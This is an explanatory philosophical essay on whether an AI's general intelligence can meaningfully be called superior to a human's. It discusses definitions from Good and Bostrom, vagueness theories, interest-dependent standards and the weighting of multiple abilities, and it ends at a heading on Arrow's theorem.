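# Can an AI's general intelligence be called superior to a human's?

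## The claim that AI could be superior, and the objection that superiority is subjective

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind much more intelligent than any human across most kinds of thinking. People have written about such machines since the 1960s, and the idea now underlies forecasts about science and work, as well as worries about whether humans could keep control. These discussions assume that it makes sense to say one mind is more intelligent than another in general, not just better at chess or mathematical proofs. Some critics object that calling one intelligence superior expresses a preference or uses a word with no settled meaning, and that engineers cannot build something to fit such a description. The usual answer is that the description becomes exact once someone specifies the purpose of the comparison.

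### Good's definition and Bostrom's

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at it and could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one again. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

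Taken literally, the definition requires a machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) spells out. A machine would fail to qualify if even one person matched it in one domain, such as writing limericks. The philosopher Bostrom gave a slightly less demanding definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and they perform worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

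Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* changed the wording again, defining a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) credits this sentence with formalizing the term. Bostrom also describes superintelligences as minds that outperform the best humans "across many very general cognitive domains". As Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture on the dangers of AI, Bostrom concedes that this version is vague. "Practically every field", "virtually all domains" and "many domains" differ in scope.

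Most of the ambiguity in the 2014 sentence comes from three expressions. "Greatly" does not specify an amount. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a gap like the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human, which is vivid but hard to measure. "Of interest" does not specify whose interest. "Humans" could mean the average adult, the leading expert or a whole research institute with its computers.

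"Virtually all" allows exceptions but doesn't specify how many. The phrase would be hard to do without, though, because exceptions occur even within a single game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human sees at a glance that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates the position as winning for White until somebody plays the moves out. Programs of this class still beat top grandmasters, in one 2020 match after giving away two pawns.

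### General and narrow intelligence

Chess programs are also the standard example of intelligence that is not general. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It was superhuman at chess by any ordinary standard, but it could do nothing else. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an essay written after the match by a teacher of an introductory AI course, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to this narrowness. Deep Blue could win a game but could not recognize or pick up a chess piece, or chat about the game it had just played. A narrow system performs a fixed set of tasks in a restricted domain, however well, while a general one can take on many different tasks, including ones its designers did not prepare it for.

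Generality comes in degrees. AlphaZero, a later program from the company DeepMind, reached superhuman play at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which makes it broader than Deep Blue but still very narrow compared with a ten-year-old. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, but nobody calls it superior to humans, because the claim of superiority concerns a wide range of tasks.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the term for a system with human-like breadth. According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, textbooks had defined AI by whatever problems looked difficult but solvable at the time, so the meaning of "artificial intelligence" kept changing as programs solved them. Experts therefore adopted "AGI" and "human-level AI" for the point at which machines challenge people across a sufficiently wide range of abilities. Google DeepMind defines AGI as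 an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, but there are many other definitions. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort them by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together, these distinctions give eight possible kinds of AGI.

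In the same paper, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and he and everyone else are bad at it compared with the best programs. In their view, evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people mistake this limited set of abilities for generality because they cannot perceive what they are missing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who contributed to the paper, had already said in a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called this "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder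 and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Both sides can be right, since one is talking about an idealized brain and the other about actual brains. But the claim that an AI could be superior doesn't require humans to be general in any absolute sense. It requires a machine to outperform people over a range of tasks wide enough to be called general. LeCun seems to accept this. A commenter in the online discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* was puzzled that LeCun denies there is such a thing as AGI and also expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

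### The objection, step by step

People usually raise the objection to superiority in separate remarks, such as ones about IQ or shifting standards, but together these remarks form an argument.

1. To be superior is to be better by some standard.
2. Standards of intelligence are subjective or vague.
3. So no fact makes one mind superior to another overall.
4. Nobody can build, or test for, something that is not a matter of fact.
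5. So nobody can build an AI that beats humans across the board.

Hardly anyone would quarrel with the opening statement. The others all have some support in print, though mostly for weaker versions.

The economist Ismail (2022) writes in *Political economy of superhuman AI* that deciding whether a machine is superhuman "inevitably involves subjective human judgements". People now widely agree that machines are superhuman at chess. But in games that are not simply won or lost, such as bargaining games in which both players can gain, it is often unclear what would count as superhuman play.

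The closest result to the third statement is in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026). Majumdar defines AGI formally and argues that claims about it are "not false but undefined" until the speaker names the tasks, how often each comes up, how they are scored and the resources allowed. On this view, saying only "this system is generally intelligent" would be like saying "the shop is to the left" without saying what it is to the left of.

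The fourth statement, about building and testing, draws on a worry about scientific practice. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that poorly specified goals produce claims that no experiment can refute and tests that do not measure what they are meant to. This is a real problem, but it is not enough to establish the objection. They advise researchers to set several specific goals and do not argue that powerful systems are impossible. Majumdar expressly declines to dispute that AI systems are becoming more capable.

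The weakest step in the objection is the one to the third statement, which follows from the first two only if a comparison that rests on a subjective or vague standard cannot be true. People who raise the objection usually leave this assumption unstated, and it is not obviously true. How plausible it seems depends a good deal on what one means by "subjective".

### Four complaints in one word

Sometimes the complaint is vagueness, the lack of a sharp cutoff. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. "Greatly exceeds", "virtually all" and "human-level" are vague in the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also describe "human-level" as shifting, since people treated mastery of chess as a summit of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that it did not show much. Vagueness supports the second half of premise 2, that standards are vague,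 and gives some support to premise 4, since builders may not agree on whether they have met a vague standard.

A different objection is that the answer depends on what one cares about. A parent may judge a flat near the school better situated than one near the station, while a commuter judges the reverse, and both can be using precise standards. This is called interest-relativity, and it supports the other half of premise 2, that standards are subjective. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) traces the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to conflicting values. It treats the conflict as legitimate, because political, social and ethical values should shape what people count as intelligent. The paper objects to the priority given to economic value in OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

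Plurality is the objection that intelligence consists of many abilities with no agreed weighting. A diner may know exactly what she wants from a restaurant, good food and a quiet room, and still be unable to say whether the one with better food beats the quieter one. The writer Kevin Kelly has made this objection central to a popular case against superhuman AI, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a careful version. Suppose somebody lists every type of cognitive task, weights each one, scores a system on all of them and combines the results into a single number. Another scoring method, about as plausible, will always give a very different number. Plurality therefore supports statement 3 directly, without premise 2. Even if every ability had an exact and undisputed test, there might be no fact about which mind is superior overall. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general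 intelligence distinction* (2021) proposes in a footnote that an increase in intelligence should mean a gain on one or more dimensions with no loss on any other. A mind that was ahead in that way would be ahead under any weighting, but the proposal doesn't rank two minds that are each better at something.

Sometimes the disagreement is only about what a word means. Two people arguing about which curry is hotter may find that one means temperature and the other means chilli. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists three things that researchers have meant by "general intelligence": an inner property that shows up as a common factor in people's test scores, the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, and the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. A machine could do well on one and badly on another. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the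 foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun holds that real intelligence appears only when one solves new problems without prior training, and so denies that today's language models are intelligent at all. Someone who counts accumulated knowledge and skill as intelligence can disagree with him without either having a fact wrong. This kind of ambiguity relies on premise 1, which mentions "some standard" without naming it. It also helps premise 4 until people say which meaning they intend, because before then there is nothing definite to test. It gives the objection the least lasting support of the four, because stating the intended meaning removes it.

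### The reply, step by step

Defenders of the claim accept that superiority requires a standard, and even that standards depend on people's interests, but they disagree with the objectors about what follows.

1. People compare minds in some context, and the context supplies a purpose.
2. The purpose selects a measure: which tasks count and for how much, how to score them, and what resources each side may use.
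3. By that measure, the comparison has an answer.
4. So, in that context, it is a fact whether an AI is superior to humans, and engineers can aim at the target and test whether they have hit it.

A removal firm can decide which of two vans is better without a general theory of what makes a van good, by comparing how much furniture each carries per trip and whether the price is acceptable. Similarly, a laboratory director who wants to know whether an AI could take over the research staff's work has a rough list of tasks and a sense of which ones matter.

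Majumdar's formal treatment seemed to favour the objection, but it supports the reply equally well. Once someone has specified the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring and the resources, a system's generality is its average score over tasks drawn in those proportions. For example, an AI might score 0.9 out of 1 on proofs and 0.3 on household repairs, while a person scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the two kinds of task come up equally often, the person is ahead, 0.65 to 0.60. If proofs make up sixty percent of the work, the AI is ahead, 0.66 to 0.62. Neither result is a matter of opinion, but a modest change in the mixture reversed the verdict. Majumdar proves that even arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. A purpose therefore has to determine the measure quite precisely before the answer is secure, and most purposes do not.

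The answer also depends on whose purpose is used. The removal firm has a single purpose, but the public argument about superintelligence includes employers, scientists, generals and worried parents, and there is no obvious way to choose among their measures. A defender of the reply can correctly say that each of them gets an answer, but the original claim was about superiority in general, and separate answers may not be enough to support it.

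Ismail's paper concedes that superiority is subjective but still defines it. A superhuman AGI must outperform a representative human in at least one game, must never be outperformed in any, and must never play in a way that experts judge below average. Ismail then proves that no such machine can exist, given certain assumptions. The human may read the machine's source code and choose the best response to its strategy, while the machine may not copy the human's brain to predict what the human will do. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns to continue or stop while the total payoff grows, and a player who knows the other's strategy can come out ahead. By this definition, a machine that outplayed everyone at every other game would not be superhuman if it lost this one to an opponent reading its code. The definition is almost entirely exact and gives an answer, but it is much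 less clear that anyone worried about Good's ultraintelligent machine was asking that question.

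## Whether a vague or interest-dependent comparison can be true

The objection relies on the unstated assumption that a comparison cannot be true if its standard is vague or subjective. Philosophers have debated the part about vagueness since antiquity, mostly using simpler words than "intelligent" as examples.

### Heaps and clear cases

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Two grains don't either, since one extra grain surely can't make the difference, and by the same reasoning neither do three. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The same argument can be made about any word that is true at one end of a series of cases and false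 at the other, if each case differs only slightly from the next.

"More intelligent than a chimpanzee" is a vague phrase. A newborn baby is not more intelligent than an adult chimp, and one more day never seems to change that, so by the same reasoning no thirty-year-old is either. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, sensibly responds that a person does become more intelligent than a chimp at some point, even though the exact day is hard to identify.

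A few philosophers accept the paradoxical conclusion. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler both argued in 1979 that words like "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. But the argument also runs backwards. If a million grains make a heap and removing one never matters, then a single grain makes a heap. Anyone who accepted both directions would have to say that every pile both is and isn't a heap, so Unger and Wheeler accept only the direction that denies heaps. Their position is consistent, but it is of little use to someone who wants to show that AI in particular cannot be superior to people, since by the same reasoning adults are not more intelligent than newborns.

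Most philosophers instead reject the claim that one grain never makes a difference, and they disagree mainly about how it could. Epistemicists think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains and that nobody can know the number. According to Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can survey all of that use or work out how it fixes the boundary. Someone who correctly classified a case very near the boundary would only be lucky. If this is right, "this AI is more intelligent than that person" is either true or false even in the hardest cases, and premise 3 of the objection, that no fact makes one mind superior overall, is mistaken. However, even epistemicists admit that hidden exact boundaries are hard to believe in.

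Supervaluationists think nothing has settled where a vague word's boundary lies. The word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it exact. "Tall", for example, could reasonably mean at least 180 centimetres, or at least 183. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So it is true that a man of 200 centimetres is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 181 centimetres is. On this view, it is true that one mind is more intelligent than another if that is true on every acceptable sharpening of "more intelligent".

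This view has an odd consequence. Every sharpening of "heap" sets a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, so it is true that some number is the smallest, even though this isn't true of any particular number. It is also unclear where the range of acceptable sharpenings ends. These are difficulties for a theory of logic, but they arise in the middle of the series and don't affect the clear cases at its ends. Several other theories, including ones that give sentences degrees of truth, also keep the clear cases. Vagueness therefore doesn't support premise 3 as a general claim, but it does support the weaker claim that, while AI systems improve, there may be a period in which the question of superiority has no answer, or none that anyone could know.

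### When the comparison itself is vague

"Tall" is vague, but "taller than" is nearly exact. If comparisons of intelligence were equally exact, vagueness would give the objection little support. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that comparisons based on several qualities are often vague too.

Their example is health. Bill has excellent muscles and bones and a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his. They imagine a long series of possible Suzys who differ only in the heart, each slightly healthier than the one before. The first Suzy has a worse heart than Bill and is clearly not as healthy as he is, while the last has a far better heart and is clearly at least as healthy. Yet no single small improvement seems to make her at least as healthy as Bill, so "at least as healthy as" leads to its own sorites paradox.

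D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain this by supposing that there are several acceptable ways to combine the qualities into an overall ranking, and they use voting theory to argue that this is usually so. A comparison is determinately true if it holds in every ranking produced in an acceptable way. Their account is compatible with both epistemicism and supervaluationism.

An AI can take Suzy's place in the same series. Suppose a person scores 50 out of 100 at mathematical proofs and 80 at planning. The AI's planning score stays at 60, while its developers raise its score for proofs one point at a time. Suppose also that the two scales are comparable, and that any weighting that gives proofs between one third and two thirds of the total is acceptable.

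| | Proofs count one third | Proofs count half | Proofs count two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| AI with 54 for proofs | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| AI with 66 for proofs | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| AI with 78 for proofs | 66 | 69 | 72 |
| AI with 96 for proofs | 72 | 78 | 84 |

If the AI scores 54 for proofs, it is already the better mathematician, but the person is ahead overall on every acceptable weighting. At 66 or 78, the AI is ahead on some weightings and behind on others, so the comparison is borderline. Above 90, the AI is ahead on all of them, although it is still worse at planning than the person. A mind can therefore be clearly superior overall even if it is worse at some things.

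This result depends heavily on the range of acceptable weightings. If proofs could also count for only a quarter of the total, the person would score 72.5 on that weighting, and an AI with a perfect score for proofs would score 70. No AI in the series would then be clearly superior. So how vague "more intelligent" is matters more than whether it is vague at all. To defend premise 3, an objector has to argue that the acceptable weightings for intelligence differ so widely that no realistic machine could be ahead on all of them. That claim is much more specific than "intelligence is vague" and needs its own evidence.

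Some philosophers would say that in the middle of the table, neither the AI nor the person is at least as intelligent as the other, which is a gap in the ranking rather than vagueness. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards thinking that one of the two is at least as intelligent as the other, though it may be indeterminate which. The top and bottom of the table are the same on either view.

### Paradigm cases without a bright line

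Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, relied on clear cases to argue in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They concede that there is no "bright line" test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. But they say people can still recognize that humans have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator doesn't. They propose judging machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence from conversation and problem-solving.

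In an account of the work for the University of California, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level is olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. The four researchers held that leading language models had reached the lower two levels. They distinguished general intelligence from superintelligence, so even if their conclusion is correct, it does not mean that AI was superior to people. But their method would also work for superiority, since some minds are clearly more intelligent overall than others, such as an adult's compared with a newborn's.

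Many of the published replies argue against judging intelligence by performance. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible typed question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares the four researchers to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. Pyrite is also yellow, and a definition based on tasks likewise cannot separate intelligence from a good imitation of it. The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci, in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), adds that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do.

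Good and Bostrom defined superiority by performance, so a machine that imitated intelligence well enough to surpass everyone at science and strategy would meet their definitions. The replies above would be serious if superiority instead meant having a better inner process. A commenter on Feser's post similarly argued that the consequences would be massive whether or not the machine was "really" intelligent.

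A comment under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, raises a stronger objection to the argument from paradigm cases. The commenter imagines aliens who arrive on Earth and introduce their favourite pastime, staring at a rock. It is a kind of play, but it involves no strategy or choices, so it is unclear whether it is a game. Everybody can name clear examples of games, but those examples don't settle the question, because nobody chose them with rock-staring in mind.

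Philosophers have long known that past usage of a word may not settle how it applies to an unfamiliar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* recalls John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. People have always identified one another by body and memory together, so past usage doesn't settle which man is now in the cobbler's bed. Similarly, people who could solve advanced math problems could almost always solve elementary ones, so nobody needed a rule for applying "intelligent" to a mind that could solve only the advanced ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that language models sometimes solve advanced problems but fail at elementary ones. *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

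The reply shows that an AI can be a borderline case even when it does very well on most of the evidence, but not that it must remain one. The aliens could add rules, scores and opponents to their staring until nobody doubted that it was a game. An AI that stopped failing at elementary problems would likewise look less like a borderline case. The table above also shows how a large enough lead can settle an overall comparison even while a weakness remains.

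The four researchers make their case easier by narrowing the range of tasks. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that they first describe general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, but later dismiss tasks that need a body as biased towards humans. Either range of tasks is defensible, but the two can lead to different conclusions about the same machine.

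### Facts that depend on an interest

A comparison can also be true when it depends on what somebody cares about. If a parent choosing a flat has decided that living near the school matters most, "this flat is better situated for us" can be true, and the parent can be wrong about whether it is.

In the philosopher Delia Graff Fara's theory of vagueness, whether a vague word applies depends on people's interests. In her example, someone is choosing a cherry tree for the yard. Two trees of nearly the same height count as equally tall for this purpose, because telling them apart isn't worth the trouble. As the person's attention moves along a row of trees, the boundary of "tall" moves too, and it never falls between the two trees they are considering. Fara held that the boundary is still exact at every moment. Whether or not she was right, her theory shows that one can treat a word as thoroughly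 dependent on interests and still think that sentences containing it are true or false.

Specifying an interest doesn't remove vagueness, however. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases, and so does "more useful than my present research staff". A laboratory director with clear priorities may find an AI and a postdoctoral researcher too close in usefulness to rank.

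Dependence on interests becomes a serious problem when people disagree about which interest should decide. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tests the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under definitions based on performance but failed under three other kinds: those based on both depth and breadth of ability, on the psychology of human abilities, and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It couldn't be judged under economic definitions, because evidence was lacking on whether the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result is better seen as an illustration than as a measurement. But the definitions measure different things, so their disagreement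 doesn't depend on fine judgements in the scoring.

More evidence about the machines would not necessarily end such a dispute. Aguilera Briones recalls that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. He compares the term to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, words that competent users keep disagreeing about because they use them to praise as well as to describe.

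Financial interests can sharpen the disagreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That standard is exact enough for an accountant to check, but a school or an army has no reason to adopt it. A mediocre system might meet it if it were marketed well, while a brilliant system that its makers gave away would fail.

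In a case like this, all sides can agree that the machine qualifies if profit is what matters and doesn't if learning speed is what matters. They can still disagree about which standard should trigger a law or a contract, and further tests of the machine wouldn't settle that. This still gives premise 3 some support, because there may be no fact about which interest should decide. But the disagreement affects the verdict only when the standards give different results. If an AI were ahead by every standard that anyone in the argument seriously held, they could all agree that it was superior without agreeing on which standard to use.

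### From "undefined" to "unbuildable"

Premise 4 is that nobody can build, or test for, something that is not a matter of fact. People often shorten this to "nobody can build what nobody has defined", which is false. A builders' merchant can deliver a heap of sand without knowing how many grains make a heap, because the load contains far more than enough.

AGI Friday quotes "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a parody of the same inference. Its mock argument is that no machine could be larger than a human, because "human-level largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and humans vary in all three. The parody is a fair criticism of the inference but less convincing as an analogy for intelligence, because a crane exceeds a person in height, weight and volume, whereas AI systems have so far been ahead in some abilities and behind in others.

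Evolution is a better example, because it produced human intelligence without a definition of it. A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence*, a blog post which complains that people use "intelligence" as an empty explanation, observes that humans did not evolve separate modules for chess and submarine tactics. Humans can still beat dogs and apes at both. Natural selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and a general ability came with it.

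Chess programs are a similar example, with engineers in place of evolution. Another commenter in the discussion says that the only way to measure a general's tactical ability would be to pit generals against each other repeatedly and see who won, which is roughly how people assess strength at chess and Go. A chess rating is calculated from a player's results against other rated players and does not depend on any account of what chess skill is, let alone intelligence. Programmers could use results to tell whether a change had made their program stronger, and they kept improving the programs until they had passed every human.

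Language models were not built from a theory of intelligence either. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

A more serious argument for impossibility rests on the lack of a model rather than the lack of a definition. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that computers can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. Much of their case concerns processes in which averages over many cases are a poor guide to a single history. They give the example of a repeated bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a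 win and a loss together multiply one gambler's money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 percent a round and ends up with almost nothing. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is unpredictable in a related and deeper way, so that success on past data never guarantees success in new situations.

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, it would be very hard to reproduce a human mind in full. But superiority requires a machine to get better results than people, and it need not get them the way people do. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modeling their brains. Like machines, people learn from limited experience and then face situations unlike it, with no guarantee of success. They still cope well enough for Landgrebe and Smith to call them intelligent, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a machine could not cope as well or better.

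Premise 4 contains some truth about training. General intelligence has no undisputed score like the one chess programmers could aim at, so developers train towards what they can score. Landgrebe and Smith invoke Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". They describe what happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that companies used to compare models. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Scores were therefore too low on some problems and too high on others. Leading models at first solved about 23 percent of a newer, harder set that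 included private code, compared with more than 70 percent of the older set, although part of the drop came from the tasks being longer and more difficult.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, blame the same incentive for systems that do well under test conditions and worse in practice. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable after small changes to the cases. These studies are evidence that scores can mislead, but only indirect evidence that abilities without a score fall behind, since progress is hard to track without measuring it. The mechanism is still plausible. A developer who wants better proofs can reward each correct one, but has no comparable signal for teaching a model when to abandon a line of research. That ability may lag unless training on something else also improves it.

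## Combining many abilities into one ranking

To call one mind more intelligent than another, we have to combine their results on many separate abilities into one comparison. If there is no correct way to do that, premise 3 of the objection can be defended without appealing to vagueness.

### Kelly's argument and Felten's reply

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Kelly thinks people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. Such a ladder would need a correct order for parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas, and nobody has evidence of one. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is much worse than humans at most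 other kinds of thinking.

In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten replied with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every center fielder in the major leagues is clearly better at the position than Felten, because every one of them is far better at each of these skills. "Better center fielder" is meaningful even though the position requires many skills, so "more intelligent" isn't meaningless merely because intelligence has many dimensions.

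Kelly also argues that no machine will ever be ahead in that way. Engineers can't optimize everything at once, so he expects a mind that does everything to be outperformed by specialized ones. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This prediction about engineering assumes that the idea of being ahead at everything makes sense. The trade-off also matters less than it seems, because an AI has to beat people, not the best specialized machine. A program that plays chess, Go and shogi might lose to one built for chess alone and still beat every human at all three games.

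Felten more or less acknowledges a limit to his reply. He expected machines to be better than people at some aspects of intelligence and worse at others for "quite a while", and the baseball example doesn't settle which is more intelligent during that period. A commenter on the post added that everyone knows which skills make a good center fielder, but there is no agreed list for intelligence.

### Model X and Model Y

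Chilson and Schwitzgebel concentrate on these mixed cases. They argue that every method of scoring general intelligence has a rival that is about as plausible. Whoever designs a method has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts and choose a formula for combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of making these decisions is arbitrary.

Much can depend on them. For example, an AI and a person might take tests in three abilities, each marked out of 100.

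| | Mathematics | Translation | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 95 | 85 | 30 |
| The person | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Their overall scores depend on the weights.

| Weights for mathematics, translation and negotiation | The AI | The person |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 76.25 | 67.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 60 | 72.5 |

Choosing equal weights is also a judgment about what matters. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, usually report an unweighted average over all their questions. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that such an average implicitly treats every question as equally valuable. In their model, the resulting harm depends on how well the questions match what people value, how easily developers can improve on each one and how much the scores fluctuate.

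The result of equal weighting also depends on how the examiners divide up the abilities. Suppose they split negotiation into haggling over prices and settling quarrels, and the AI scores 30 on both while the person scores 80 on both. With four abilities weighted equally, the person leads by 72.5 to 60. Negotiation now counts for half the total, although the examiners haven't changed their minds about its importance.

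The ranking also depends on the formula used to combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that a sensible model might keep the overall score low when a system is incompetent at something important, even if it is brilliant at other things. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root has roughly this effect. It gives the AI about 62 and the person nearly 70, although their ordinary averages are equal.

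Knowing more about the AI and the person would not settle these choices. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not at all clear that it belongs in the same measure as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of human cognition, while including it would require deciding how much seeing counts relative to puzzle-solving. They see the same difficulty in weighing a mind's accumulated knowledge against its ability to reason about something new.

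However, a very different number doesn't always change the ranking. Model Y could put the AI at 41 instead of 3.56 and still place it above the person. To support premise 3, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would need a plausible Model Y that reverses the order, and whether there is one depends on the two minds. People can disagree a good deal about the weights and still agree about who is ahead. In the example, the AI is ahead if negotiation counts for less than 23 percent of the total, and the person is ahead if it counts for more than 42 percent, however one divides the rest between mathematics and translation.

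### Dominance and rescaling

Suppose a later AI scores 98 for mathematics, 90 for translation and 85 for negotiation, leading the person by 38, 20 and 5 points. Any weighted average of these leads is positive if each ability has a positive weight, so the AI wins under every such weighting. It also wins under the cube-root formula and any other formula in which doing better at something never lowers the total.

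One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Major league center fielders dominate Felten at baseball, so no weighting of baseball skills would rank him above them.

But adding abilities to the list can end dominance. Suppose the fourth ability is comforting a frightened child, at which the AI scores 40 and the person 50. The AI no longer dominates the person, but it still has the higher total as long as comforting gets less than a third of the weight, whatever the other weights are. So losing dominance doesn't always put the ranking in serious doubt. Still, a list of human abilities could run to thousands of entries, and a machine that was behind on just one would not strictly dominate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines in some respects for as long as the two have different architectures.

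Changing the scale on which one test is marked can also change a ranking based on weighted averages, a weakness that dominance avoids. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first AI was ahead of the person by 76.25 to 67.5. Suppose the examiners mark the same negotiation answers out of 200 instead of 100, so that the AI's 30 becomes 60 and the person's 80 becomes 160. With the same weights, the person is now ahead by 87.5 to 83.75.

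Converting every score to a percentage would undo that change but not make the scales comparable, because a percentage depends on how hard the examiners made the questions. If nearly all the questions are easy, everyone scores close to 100% and the test has little effect on the average, even if harder questions would reveal large differences in ability.

### Arrow's theorem

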